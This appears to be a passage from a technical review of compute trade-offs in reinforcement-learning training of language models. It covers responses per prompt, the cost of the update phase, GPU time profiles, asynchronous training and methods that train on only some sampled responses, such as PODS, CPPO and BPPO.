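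The experiment doesn't show that pairs make better use of each response than larger groups do. All runs made the same number of passes over the data, so those with $G=16$ generated eight times as many responses and made about 2,340 updates, compared with about 290 for the runs with pairs. Training usually brings its largest gains early, so a run with $G=16$ might also have kept most of its improvement if the researchers had stopped it after an eighth of the responses. They don't report that control at matched learning rates. They do plot accuracy against training time for geometry and coding tasks, and judge pairs effective there too. On MATH, a version that replaced silent pairs with new ones overtook $G=16$ in less time.

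Wu and colleagues also argue that using pairs doesn't make the model less likely to solve hard problems. Visiting a problem eight times with two attempts each is at least as likely to produce a correct answer as visiting it once with sixteen attempts, provided the model doesn't get worse between visits. This comparison assumes an equal number of attempts, but in their experiment each problem got 20 attempts in total with pairs and 160 with groups of sixteen. At a constant success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one correct answer would be 18% with pairs and 80% with groups of sixteen.

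*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* compares group sizes at equal budgets. One response per prompt gave less gradient noise than eight, but the budget excluded the responses used to precompute the baselines. Such baselines remove the $c_3$ term, the only one that favours larger groups, and without it the best group size is always 1. The result therefore shows the value of more prompts if good baselines are available without generating extra responses.

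Its training runs are more informative about performance for a given amount of compute. They covered six domains, including mathematics, code and logic, and used the same compute budget for each method. With Qwen3-4B, RLOO with two responses per prompt averaged 56.4% over 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.8% for DAPO with eight. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, RLOO was slightly ahead, at 48.3% to 48.0%. The two algorithms differ in more than group size, but using pairs did not noticeably hurt performance here. Mixed domains should favour small groups, because the prompts' gradients differ more and $c_1$ is larger.

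The paper's own method, POISE, also samples two responses but replaces the noisy baseline with a predicted success rate. For each response, a linear regression makes this prediction from the model's internal states while it writes the *other* response, which keeps the baseline independent of the response it applies to. POISE averaged 58.1% and 49.9% on the two models, about 1.6 points above RLOO on both. A better baseline can apparently remove much of the disadvantage of sampling only two responses.

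### The case for hundreds of responses

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) reach almost the opposite conclusion, based on a much larger set of experiments that used about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours. They define the total budget as $C=BGM$, where $M$ is the number of training steps, and look for the best way to allocate it among $B$, $G$ and $M$. The main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems. The model's initial success rates were between 30% and 60% on the easy set of 6,000 problems and at most 6.25% on the hard set of 5,000.

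With 32 prompts per step, the best group size rose with the total budget and then levelled off. With small groups, accuracy rose quickly at first but stopped at a lower level, while with larger groups it kept rising for longer. On the easy set the best size reached 512, and groups of up to 2,048 brought no further gain. On the hard set the best size levelled off much earlier, and groups of 512 ended with lower accuracy. Larger groups also gave better results at high budgets with Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B, although the best size varied.

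The first experiment fixes the number of prompts at 32 rather than trading prompts for responses. Going from 8 to 512 responses per prompt therefore raises the batch from 256 to 16,384 and leaves 1/64 as many steps for the same total number of responses. According to the error formula, a larger $G$ always makes a single update more accurate when $B$ is fixed. The experiment also shows that accurate updates become more useful than frequent ones as training goes on.

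Cheng and colleagues also fixed the total number of responses per step, so more responses per prompt meant fewer prompts. On the easy set, with 8,192 responses per step, short runs did best with many prompts and few responses each. As the number of steps grew, the best group size rose and the number of prompts fell. Group size mattered far more than the number of prompts. The validation score varied over a range of 9.2% when group size $G$ changed and 1.9% when the number of prompts $B$ changed. On the hard set the ranges were 3.1% and 2.2%, and the best group size rose and fell without a steady trend.

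On easy problems, large groups mainly increased the share for which all four test answers were correct, while on hard problems they mainly increased the share with at least one correct answer. The silent-group formula could explain the easy-problem result. Once the model solves an easy problem 95% of the time, two-thirds of groups of eight contain no mistake to learn from, compared with only 4% of groups of 64.

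Cheng and colleagues stress another mechanism, interference between problems. On the easy set, the model's success rate on some problems fell from at least 30% at the start of training to near zero by the end. At the same total budget, groups of 128 responses left success rates more even across problems than groups of eight did. The researchers attribute this to updates from small groups favouring some problems at the expense of others.

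BroRL (2025) had already increased the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 512. According to Cheng and colleagues, it showed that this increase can restart progress in runs that have stopped improving with more steps. BroRL attributes the benefit to broader exploration, but very large groups are also less likely to have the same reward for every response, and a DAPO-style program discards groups that do.

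### Why the recommendations differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how often each run repeats its prompts. The easy set in *IsoCompute Playbook* has 6,000 problems. Over 300 steps, a batch of 1,024 prompts with eight responses each goes through the set about 51 times, while a batch of the same total size with 32 prompts and 256 responses each goes through it only 1.6 times. *IsoCompute Playbook* attributes the advantage of fewer prompts on this set to overfitting from repeated passes. The error formula can't capture overfitting because it measures distance from the gradient on the *training* prompts, not whether following that gradient improves accuracy on new problems.

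The optimal group size can therefore differ between a single step and a long run on a few thousand problems, so both results can be correct. The case for groups of several hundred responses would be weaker if more prompts were available.

Learning rates can also confuse comparisons between batch sizes. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with different batch sizes and counted the responses it needed to reach 77% on two years of AIME problems. With $G=8$ and the learning rate unchanged, doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts increased the number of responses needed by 67%. When they also multiplied the learning rate by $\sqrt2$, doubling the batch didn't change the number.

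With this square-root rule, training needed about the same total number of responses to reach the target at batch sizes from 512 to 8,192, a property called *batch-size invariance*. The invariance broke down at a batch size of 16,384, where training needed 60% more responses than at the reference batch size. If a comparison of group sizes changes the batch size but not the learning rate, a group size can look bad simply because the learning rate was badly tuned.

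Li and colleagues then varied the group size while holding $B\times G$ fixed. They compared 128 prompts with eight responses each to 64 prompts with sixteen, and repeated the comparison with twice as many prompts. The learning curves nearly coincided in both cases, so at these sizes learning depended on the total number of responses rather than the number of prompts. This agrees with the error formula, which gives groups of eight only about 5% more error than groups of sixteen with the constants for DAPO-Math-17k. They didn't test groups of 2 or 512, where the formula predicts larger differences.

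Both configurations in the two-response experiment used 512 responses per update, so the square-root rule would give them the same learning rate. Wu and colleagues instead gave the runs with pairs a learning rate eight times higher, because those batches contained eight times as many prompts. Some of the efficiency they attribute to pairs may come from that higher learning rate. A run with $G=16$, the higher rate and 290 updates would show whether it does.

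The evidence on hard prompts is harder to reconcile with the formula. Since $\nabla p$ equals $p$ times the mean score gradient of correct responses, $c_1$ shrinks roughly like $p^2$ as prompts get harder, while $c_3$ shrinks only like $p$. If the score gradients otherwise keep their size and variety, $G^*-1$ grows like $1/\sqrt p$ for small $p$. The formula therefore gives larger groups for harder prompts, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that the best size levelled off earlier on their hard set.

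That result came from runs with 32 prompts per step, in which a larger group also meant fewer updates. The researchers think large groups use most of their responses on problems the model still can't solve, while small groups allow more frequent updates on problems within reach. The formula also predicts little benefit from larger groups here. When $c_2$ and $c_3$ are about equal, the imperfect baseline at $G=8$ adds only a seventh to the noise from the responses, so even removing that extra noise completely would help very little. All these experiments use one group size for every prompt in a step, so they don't show whether hard prompts should get larger groups than easy ones.

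Studies also differ in which responses they count. The error formula and *IsoCompute Playbook* count every response the model generates, including those in silent groups, while Li and colleagues count only the responses left after silent groups are discarded. At a success rate of 5%, keeping 1,024 responses requires generating about 3,040 in groups of eight but only 1,830 in groups of sixteen. If the model learned equally well from both batches, using the larger groups would reduce the number of generated responses by 40%.

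But larger groups don't produce more correct responses, because that number depends only on how many responses the model generates. They only keep more failures alongside each success. In this example, the batch from groups of eight would contain about 152 correct responses and the batch from groups of sixteen about 91, so the two batches are unlikely to be equally useful. Li and colleagues didn't test this case. They had removed the problems that the model always or never solved, and their program favoured prompts with success rates near 50%, where groups of either size are almost never silent.

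## What does it cost to backpropagate through every token?

Experiments on group size mostly count generated responses, but each response kept for training must also pass through the model again in the update phase. This pass takes several times as much arithmetic as generating the response, but less time in most published measurements. The update takes about 6% to 58% of the time in a training step, which limits how much time a method can save by training on fewer responses or tokens.

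### Arithmetic

Nearly all of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass. One computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the layer's input, which is passed back to the layer below, and the other computes the gradient with respect to the layer's parameters. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and the two together take about three times as much as the forward pass alone.

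This part of the cost grows linearly with the length of the response. Attention, the operation through which each token draws on earlier ones, grows faster. The model compares the 1,000th token with 999 earlier tokens and the 10,000th with 9,999, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. For $T$ tokens and a model with $N$ parameters and $L$ layers of width $d$, a forward pass takes roughly

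$$F(T)=2NT+2Ld\,T^2$$

operations. The second term comes from about $T^2/2$ pairs of tokens, each of which costs $4d$ operations per layer.

As an example, take a model with 8 billion parameters, 36 layers and a width of 4,096, which is roughly the shape of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and ignore the prompt:

| Operations, in trillions | 2,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, parameters | 32 | 512 |
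| Forward pass, attention | 1.2 | 302 |
| Forward and backward passes | 100 | 2,440 |
| Attention's share | 4% | 37% |

The longer response has 16 times as many tokens and takes about 24.5 times as much computation. Halving its length would save 59% of that computation, compared with 51% for the shorter response. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes the computation needed to train on long responses as quadratic, but in a model of this size, attention overtakes the linear part only at about 54,000 tokens. In wider models, this happens at even greater lengths.

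Measured GPU times agree fairly well with this arithmetic. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) timed each part of a GRPO step on an Nvidia A6000 GPU and calculated the GPU time for a full step with 2,048 responses. In two settings, with mean response lengths of 4,472 and 9,579 tokens, a forward pass alone took 0.14 and 0.32 GPU-hours. The forward and backward passes and four optimiser updates together took 0.57 and 1.24 GPU-hours, about four times as much. The predicted ratio is three, or four if the program computes the forward pass twice to save memory. Training on responses 2.1 times as long took 2.2 times as much GPU time, so the time grew nearly linearly with response length in this range.

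Many GRPO training programs run the separate forward pass before the update to recompute each token's log-probability under the frozen policy. The probability ratio is calculated from these log-probabilities, and inference software can give slightly different values from training software even when the parameters are the same.

### Memory, and why generation is still slower

The forward pass stores values called *activations* for the backward pass, and these take up a lot of memory. A common estimate in 16-bit precision is 34 bytes per token, per layer, per unit of width. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this is 5 MB per token, or 10 GB for a response of 2,000 tokens and 160 GB for one of 32,000. A large training GPU typically has 80 GB. The estimate assumes that the program doesn't store attention's full table of comparisons between tokens, which would grow quadratically with sequence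 length.

Generation needs far less memory than the update. For each token, it stores only the *keys* and *values*, the vectors that later tokens use in attention, which take about 0.15 MB per token in Qwen3-8B. The update also has to hold gradients and the optimiser's running averages. With Adam, these and the parameters typically take 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for this model regardless of response length, so training programs split them across several GPUs.

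Although generation needs only a third as much arithmetic as the update phase, it is often slower because it produces one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU must read all 16 GB of parameters from memory, which takes about 5 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100. The arithmetic for that token takes about 0.04 milliseconds at a realistic speed. Generating many responses at once lets the GPU use each read for more tokens. The update phase has the complete text, so it can process all of a response's tokens in parallel.

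*Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference with a 3-billion-parameter model on eight A100 GPUs. As the number of responses per GPU rose from 8 to 512, generation time per token fell by a factor of 21, but the update ran out of memory beyond 32 responses per GPU.

### Where the time goes

Sang and colleagues trained on 16 H100s. With Qwen3-8B and responses of up to 8,192 tokens, an ordinary GRPO step took 628 seconds, including 311.5 seconds (50%) outside generation. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and responses of up to 3,000 tokens, a step took 291 seconds, including 166.6 seconds (57%) outside generation.

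In most other profiles, generation takes a larger share of the time. When Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a 16,000-token limit in *RollPacker*, generation took 66% to 72% of the time on three kinds of task, and the update took 21% to 23%. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of over 90% for generation from earlier work. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), cites shares of 70%, 85% and over 90%, but its own measurements gave 49% on responses typical of a production system and 58% on longer reasoning.

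In *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3-8B on the DAPO problems with H100s, but the update took 23.7 of 385.3 seconds, or 6%. This figure is somewhat too low because it excludes the time spent recomputing log-probabilities, which is grouped with validation and data processing in another 75.3 seconds. Even if all 75.3 seconds belonged to the update, its share would be 26%, about half of what Sang and colleagues measured.

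The number of responses per GPU probably explains much of the gap. Wang and colleagues generated 512 responses on 32 GPUs, or only 16 per GPU, which makes generation inefficient. Sang and colleagues had at least 64 per GPU. They also switched off Qwen3's long "thinking" mode, which shortens generation, and moved parameters and optimiser data to the CPU's memory when the GPUs weren't using them, which can lengthen the update.

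The time the update takes depends on the *total* number of tokens, but when generation and the update take turns, generation can't end until the *longest* response is finished. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, three-quarters of the responses were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached 16,000. GPUs with only short responses finished early and sat idle. A few very long responses can therefore greatly increase generation's share of the total time without adding much to the update.

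Generation's share of the cost of a step depends on the batch size on each GPU, even if the responses stay the same. In the shorter-response setting of *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, that share was 69% when the calculation assumed 64 responses on each of 32 GPUs, and 52% when it used the generation speed measured on a batch of 256.

Faster inference software also increases the update's share of each training step. In *speculative decoding*, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in a single pass, which speeds up generation without changing the distribution of responses. Wang and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B on simulated office tasks with sequences of up to 32,768 tokens. Generation time fell from 78.7 to 33.2 seconds per step, while update time rose from 35.4 to 40.4 seconds because the update now also trained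 the draft model. The update's share of step time grew from 25% to 41%.

The update's share of training time varies most on tasks in which a model takes many actions and reads the results. Yu, Mo and colleagues (2026) found in *psRL* that the update took 19% to 32% of the time when each complete sequence of actions was one training example. Some newer methods make every intermediate step a separate example, or branch into several continuations from a shared beginning. These methods produce many more examples with little extra generation, and the update's share rose to as much as 40% to 58%. On one web-shopping task, making each step an example increased the update time more than fivefold and barely changed generation time. In contrast, *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained models to operate a computer on 192 and 512 GPUs, and generation took most of the time while the training GPUs were often idle.

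### The most that a cheaper update can save

If the update takes a share $u$ of the step and a method removes a fraction $s$ of the update, the new step takes $1-su$ times as long. The speed-up is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1-su}$$

For Qwen3-8B in the runs by Sang and colleagues, halving the update would save 156 of 628 seconds, a speed-up of 1.33. Even an update that took no time at all would leave 316.5 seconds of generation, so the speed-up can't exceed 1.98. Other measured profiles give very different limits:

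| Training run | Update's share | Speed-up if halved | Speed-up if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics (Sang and colleagues) | 57% | 1.40 | 2.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (Sang and colleagues) | 50% | 1.33 | 1.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, office tasks, speculative decoding (Wang and colleagues) | 41% | 1.26 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3-8B, office tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 25% | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics (Gao and colleagues) | 23% | 1.13 | 1.30 |
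| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (Wang and colleagues) | 6% | 1.03 | 1.07 |

These limits apply to the time per step, so a method that needs more steps to reach the same accuracy gains less. They also hold only if generation time doesn't change. *BPPO* reports speed-ups of 5.22×, 1.62× and 1.39× in three settings from updating on two of 32 responses over the same number of steps. For the update alone to account for the largest speed-up, it would have had to take at least 81% of the original time. But the model also learned to write shorter responses, which reduced generation time.

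### When both phases run at once

The limits change in *asynchronous* training, where one set of GPUs generates new responses while another trains on finished ones. *Bidirectional Resource Scheduling for Disaggregated and Asynchronous RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that the time per step is then close to the longer of the two phases instead of their sum.

If a second set of 16 GPUs handled the update for Qwen3-8B, the 316.5 seconds of generation and the 311.5-second update could overlap. A step would then take about 316.5 seconds instead of 628, which is 1.98 times as fast but uses twice as many GPUs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) likewise puts the maximum gain from separate GPUs at about twofold, when the phases are equally long, and the usual saving at 25% to 50% of the step time. Copying the new parameters to the generating GPUs adds very little time. In the paper's test, 27 GB took 0.019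 seconds over a fast connection.

With these two sets of GPUs, halving the update time would not shorten the step, because generation would still take 316.5 seconds. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the update is the longer phase, halving it would cut the step from 166.6 to 124.7 seconds, a 1.34x speed-up. Shortening the update further wouldn't increase the speed-up, because generation would then be the longer phase.

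An update that takes less compute can still free some training GPUs for generation. If generation sped up in proportion to the number of GPUs, moving about five of the 16 training GPUs would recover the full 1.33 for Qwen3-8B. Generation often scales much less well than that. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on software-engineering tasks, and going from 16 to 24 generating GPUs cut generation time by only 10.3%. Even with 32 GPUs for generation and eight for training, generation took 4.5 times as long as the update. They estimate that generation would still take 216 seconds with unlimited GPUs, compared with 164 for the update. Reducing the update's compute couldn't shorten the step in that system, though it could reduce the number of training GPUs.

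The balance differs for mathematics. *OrchestrRL* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with 40 GPUs for generation and 32 for the update. When the update uses nearly half of the GPUs, reducing the update's compute could save a lot of hardware.

Asynchronous training also reduces idle time, because the training GPUs don't wait for the slowest response. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) measured an average GPU utilisation of 93.2% for its asynchronous system and 45.2% for veRL, a widely used training program. But some responses come from an older version of the policy, which Gao and colleagues warn can reduce accuracy and stability.

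### Savings that leave the gradient unchanged

Several techniques reduce the memory or arithmetic needed for the update without dropping any response or token. They give the same gradient apart from rounding, so the savings don't reduce the learning signal.

**Activation checkpointing** saves memory but adds arithmetic. The program stores only the input to each layer during the forward pass and recomputes the layer's other activations when the backward pass reaches it. For the 32,000-token response in the example, the layer inputs take 9.4 GB and the activations of the layer being recomputed take another 4.5 GB, for a total of about 14 GB instead of 160. The program performs nearly all of the forward pass twice, which raises the arithmetic by a third, from the equivalent of three forward passes to four. Sang and colleagues used checkpointing in all their runs, so the 311.5 seconds include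 this extra work.

**Micro-batching with gradient accumulation** works because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The program runs a few responses through the forward and backward passes, adds their gradient to a running total, discards their activations and moves on to the next few. The optimiser updates the parameters only after the last micro-batch. To keep the gradient exact, the program must divide by the number of responses or tokens in the whole batch, not in each micro-batch.

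Micro-batching limits memory to what one micro-batch needs, but processing the micro-batches one after another takes time. Xu and colleagues found that micro-batching greatly slowed training once the update no longer fitted in memory. They attribute this to extra communication between GPUs and a longer update. Splitting the batch doesn't increase the total arithmetic, though, so much of the slowdown comes from having more responses to process. Very small micro-batches also leave part of the GPU's capacity unused.

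Sang and colleagues combined both techniques, with 16 responses per GPU in each micro-batch, and peak memory averaged 47.7 GB for Qwen3-8B. Without checkpointing, the activations of a single response at the 8,192-token limit would take about 41 GB by the estimate above. If a response is too long to fit in memory even as its own micro-batch, a program can split it across several GPUs, which then have to exchange keys and values.

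**Sequence packing** avoids computation on padding. GPUs process rectangular blocks of data, so a simple program pads every response in a micro-batch to the length of the longest one. With seven responses of 1,000 tokens and one of 16,000, the block has 128,000 positions, and 82% of them are padding. Packing joins the responses end to end, which takes only 23,000 positions, and masks attention so that tokens in one response can't attend to tokens in another.

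The gain from packing depends on how much the response lengths vary, and it is small if the program already groups responses of similar length. Packing also makes it harder to divide the work evenly among GPUs. By the formula for the 8-billion-parameter model, one response of 16,000 tokens takes 27% more arithmetic than sixteen responses of 1,000, because the arithmetic for attention depends on the length of each response. If the program gives every GPU the same number of tokens, some GPUs will finish early.

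**Computing the shared prompt once** avoids the repetition in an ordinary update, which processes the same prompt $G$ times, once for each response in the group. *Prefix Grouper* (Liu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) places one copy of the prompt before all the responses and splits attention into two calculations. In the first, the prompt's tokens attend only to the prompt. In the second, each response's tokens attend to the prompt and to earlier tokens of the same response. Liu and colleagues prove that the gradient is identical to that of the ordinary method.

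For a prompt of $L_p$ tokens and a group of $G$ responses of $L_r$ tokens each, the method reduces the number of processed tokens from $G(L_p+L_r)$ to $L_p+GL_r$. As the prompt becomes much longer than the responses, the new count approaches $1/G$ of the original. With a 16,384-token prompt and eight 1,000-token responses, the method would process 82% fewer tokens. Prompts this long occur when the model has to read a document or watch a video.

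Sharing the prompt saves very little in mathematics. In one setting in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, prompts averaged 166 tokens and responses 4,472, so sharing the prompt across a group of eight would remove 3.1% of the tokens. In the other setting, prompts averaged 174 tokens and responses 9,579, and it would remove 1.6%.

The method is much more useful for tasks with many actions, where training examples often share long beginnings. Yu and colleagues found that, across four tasks, these shared beginnings contained 12% to 53% of tokens when each complete sequence was one example, and 73% to 95% when each step was a separate example that repeated all the earlier ones. Their system, psRL, processes each shared beginning once and increased training throughput by a factor of up to 5.2. If the update took 58% of the time in a run, speeding it up by that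 maximum would make the whole step about 1.9 times as fast.

To share a beginning among examples, the program must either send them all to the same GPU, which can divide the work unevenly, or use extra memory to store the beginning's keys and values for later micro-batches. psRL stores them so that it can spread examples more evenly, and deletes them as soon as no remaining example needs them.

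## Can the update use only some of the responses?

A program can also save computation by dropping some responses from the update. In the methods below, the model still generates a full group and the checker scores every response, but the program backpropagates through only some of them. Generation takes as long as before, so the update's share of the step time still limits the speed-up, unless the method also changes the batch size or the length of the responses.

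### Keeping the highest and lowest rewards

Xu and colleagues call their method PODS (policy optimisation with down-sampling). The model generates $n$ responses to a prompt, and the program trains on the set of $m$ responses whose rewards have the largest variance. There are almost 500 trillion ways to choose 16 responses out of 64, so the program can't compare them all.

A subset with the highest reward variance can always be formed from the $j$ highest and $m-j$ lowest rewards, for some $j$. If a subset contains a reward below its mean and leaves out an even lower one, swapping the two never lowers the variance. The same holds for leaving out a higher reward above the mean, so repeated swaps lead to a subset of this form. The program therefore sorts the rewards, tries every $j$ from 0 to $m$ and keeps the split with the highest variance. Running totals of the rewards and their squares make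 each trial fast, so sorting takes most of the time and the whole procedure takes $O(n\log n)$ steps.

With 0/1 rewards and an even $m$, the rule selects $m/2$ correct and $m/2$ incorrect responses. If one class has fewer than $m/2$ responses, the rule selects all of them and fills the remaining places from the other class.

A small update works better with a balanced mix of correct and incorrect responses than with a random subset. Suppose 8 of 64 responses are correct, and score gradients have the same variance $V$ within each class. If the program trains on all 64, the difference between the class means has variance $V(1/8+1/56)=0.14V$. Training on 16 responses, eight from each class, raises this to $0.25V$, a factor of 1.75. A typical random choice of 16 contains two correct responses and 14 incorrect ones, which raises it to $0.57V$, a factor of 4.

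Xu and colleagues compared PODS with GRPO in six settings. They measured how long each method took to reach 99% of GRPO's peak accuracy:

| Model, task and hardware | PODS: generated / trained on | GRPO: generated / trained on | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K, one L40S | 64 / 16 | 16 / 16 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, GSM8K, one L40S | 64 / 16 | 8 / 8 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH, one L40S | 32 / 8 | 16 / 16 | 2.0 |
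| Qwen2.5-3B, chemistry, one L40S | 64 / 16 | 16 / 16 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K, eight H100s | 512 / 128 | 512 / 512 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K, eight A100s | 512 / 128 | 512 / 512 | 1.7 |

The speed-up was at least 1.7 in every setting, but the comparison differed between settings. In the four single-GPU runs, GRPO generated fewer responses than PODS. PODS took longer per step but needed fewer steps, so these runs show a benefit from generating more responses and choosing among them, not that GRPO could discard three-quarters of its own responses without harm. In the setting with the largest speed-up, PODS also trained on twice as many responses as GRPO, although the paper describes the training batches in the single-GPU runs as equal.

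Only the last two settings hold the number of generated responses fixed. Even in those settings, the training software tied generation to gradient accumulation, so GRPO generated responses in batches of 32 and PODS in batches of 128. Larger batches make generation more efficient, which may explain part of the 1.7× speedup.

In the first setting, Xu and colleagues also kept $m$ at 16 and varied $n$ from 16 to 256. Over about six hours of training, generating 64 responses gave the best results, and 16 and 256 the worst. With 16, the update uses every response, so the method is ordinary GRPO. With 256, according to their slides, generation takes so long that the model completes too few training steps. The best $n$ therefore depends on how fast the hardware generates text. With $n$ fixed at 64, accuracy held up well as $m$ fell from 16 to 8 and suffered only at 4 or below. Xu and colleagues recommend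 generating two to four times as many responses as the update uses.

More generation also makes silent groups rarer, so PODS can learn from many prompts that would have given GRPO nothing at $G=16$.

### Ranking by absolute advantage

An earlier method, CPPO (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), computes advantages from the full group of responses to each prompt, then keeps the few responses with the largest absolute advantages. Its rationale is that a response's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its advantage, so responses with advantages near zero seem safe to drop. The program computes the advantages before it runs the responses through the model again, so it can skip that step for the dropped ones. It fills the freed space in the batch with responses to additional prompts, pruned in the same way.

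With 0/1 rewards, this ranking has an odd effect. If $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, the absolute advantages are

$$|\hat A_+|=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad |\hat A_-|=\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

The rarer class therefore has the larger absolute advantage. With 12 of 16 responses correct, the correct ones have advantages of 0.58 and the incorrect ones −1.73. A program that keeps four responses keeps the four incorrect ones and has no correct response to contrast them with. With 4 of 16 correct, it keeps only the correct ones. When the classes are equal in size, all the responses tie.

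The rewards in *CPPO* avoid this problem only some of the time. A response earns 1 point for the required format and up to 2 for a correct answer. In the paper's example, a correct, well-formatted response has an advantage of 2.01, a badly formatted correct one has 0.69, a well-formatted wrong one has 0.04, and one that fails on both counts has −1.26. The ranking therefore puts a good response and a bad one at the top. But once every response follows the format, the only rewards left are 1 and 3, if all correct answers earn the full 2 points. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the same advantages as 0/1 rewards, so the ranking again favours the rarer class. Filling the batch with responses from other prompts doesn't restore the contrast within a prompt.

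Lin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, generating 16 responses to each prompt:

| Responses kept | GSM8K accuracy | Speed-up | MATH accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (GRPO) | 77.1% | 1.00 | 75.2% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 77.7% | 1.81 | 75.2% | 1.65 |
| 4 | 78.8% | 3.27 | 77.2% | 2.62 |
| 2 | 80.4% | 4.89 | 75.2% | 3.51 |
| 1 | 78.2% | 8.32 | 72.8% | 4.05 |

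The conference version of *CPPO* lowers its headline speed-ups slightly, from 8.32 to 7.98 on GSM8K and from 3.51 to 3.48 on MATH.

Most of this speed-up can't come from updating on fewer responses. On MATH, dropping half of the responses without refilling the batch cut training time by 19%, making it 1.23 times as fast. If halving the work on responses saves 19% of the time, all of that work takes about 37%, so eliminating it would make training at most 1.6 times as fast. The rest of the speed-up comes from refilling the batch, which puts more prompts into each step and so reduces the number of steps in a pass over the data.

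The three-point gain in accuracy on GSM8K is also doubtful. *BPPO* repeated the comparison with three runs per method, again keeping two of 16 responses. CPPO reached 76.9% and GRPO 76.6%, so accuracy held up, but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

CPPO can work even when it keeps only one class because, under the conditions discussed earlier, raising the probability of correct responses and lowering that of incorrect ones both move the model along $\nabla p$ on average. But an update from one class is noisier and can't cancel a component that both classes share. In another experiment in *BPPO*, training on two responses of the same class gave lower accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH than training on one from each class. That experiment used the same class for every prompt, though, while CPPO mixes correct responses to hard prompts with incorrect responses to easy ones.

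### One correct and one incorrect response

BPPO keeps the shortest correct and the shortest incorrect response from each mixed group, but computes advantages from the full group. The full method also limits the update to the beginning of each selected response.

A pair from each prompt would leave most of the batch empty. *Adaptive completion scheduling* therefore draws more prompts, until the number of selected responses matches the number in an ordinary GRPO update. At $G=16$, this means eight times as many prompts per step and an eighth as many steps per pass over the data. A matched-step comparison turns the scheduling off, so that BPPO takes as many steps as GRPO. The difference is large, as these results from *BPPO* for the full method show:

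| Task and group size | GRPO accuracy | BPPO with scheduling | BPPO with matched steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, $G=16$ | 76.6% | 75.9%, 5.90× | 76.1%, 3.28× |
| MATH, $G=16$ | 46.0% | 45.6%, 6.08× | 46.2%, 1.51× |
| Geometry3K, $G=16$ | 48.9% | 48.9%, 2.73× | 51.9%, 1.35× |
| GSM8K, $G=32$ | 77.0% | 73.8%, 8.80× | 77.5%, 5.60× |
| MATH, $G=32$ | 46.1% | 44.8%, 8.70× | 48.2%, 1.76× |
| Geometry3K, $G=32$ | 49.3% | 49.9%, 2.08× | 50.2%, 1.56× |

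The models have 1.5 billion parameters for GSM8K, 3 billion for MATH and 4 billion for Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K reached 93.9% with BPPO and 93.3% with GRPO, and BPPO took less than a fifth of the time.

On MATH at $G=16$, updating on fewer tokens and having shorter responses together account for a factor of 1.51. Scheduling accounts for another factor of 4. GRPO could also use larger prompt batches without dropping responses. Larger batches make generation more efficient, reduce the time GPUs spend waiting for the longest response and spread the fixed overhead of a step over more data. If the updates didn't fit in memory, the program could use gradient accumulation.

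Scheduling cut BPPO's training time on MATH from 8,382 to 2,079 seconds. As a rough estimate, if it saved GRPO the same 6,303 seconds, GRPO's time would halve, from 12,638 to about 6,300 seconds, and BPPO would be three times as fast as GRPO instead of six. GRPO would probably save less than that, because some of BPPO's saving comes from enlarging updates that were too small to keep the GPUs busy, a problem GRPO doesn't have. *BPPO* reports no GRPO run with larger prompt batches, so their effect on GRPO's accuracy is also unknown.

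Taking fewer steps seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. At $G=32$, BPPO with scheduling lost 3.1 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH compared with GRPO. CPPO, which also refilled its batches, lost 3.3 and 0.8 points. BPPO's drop in accuracy disappeared when it took as many steps as GRPO, so keeping only two of 32 responses probably didn't cause it. The scheduled runs took a sixteenth as many steps at the same learning rate, and a higher rate might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

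The models also learned to write much less. At $G=16$, average response length fell by 44% on GSM8K, 51% on MATH and 46% on Geometry3K, although the reward didn't mention length. An experiment on GSM8K traces this to the choice of the shortest responses:

| Selected pair | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random correct, random incorrect | 76.8% | 248 | 2,637 s |
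| Shortest correct, shortest incorrect | 76.6% | 159 | 2,270 s |
| Longest correct, longest incorrect | 75.5% | 297 | 2,847 s |
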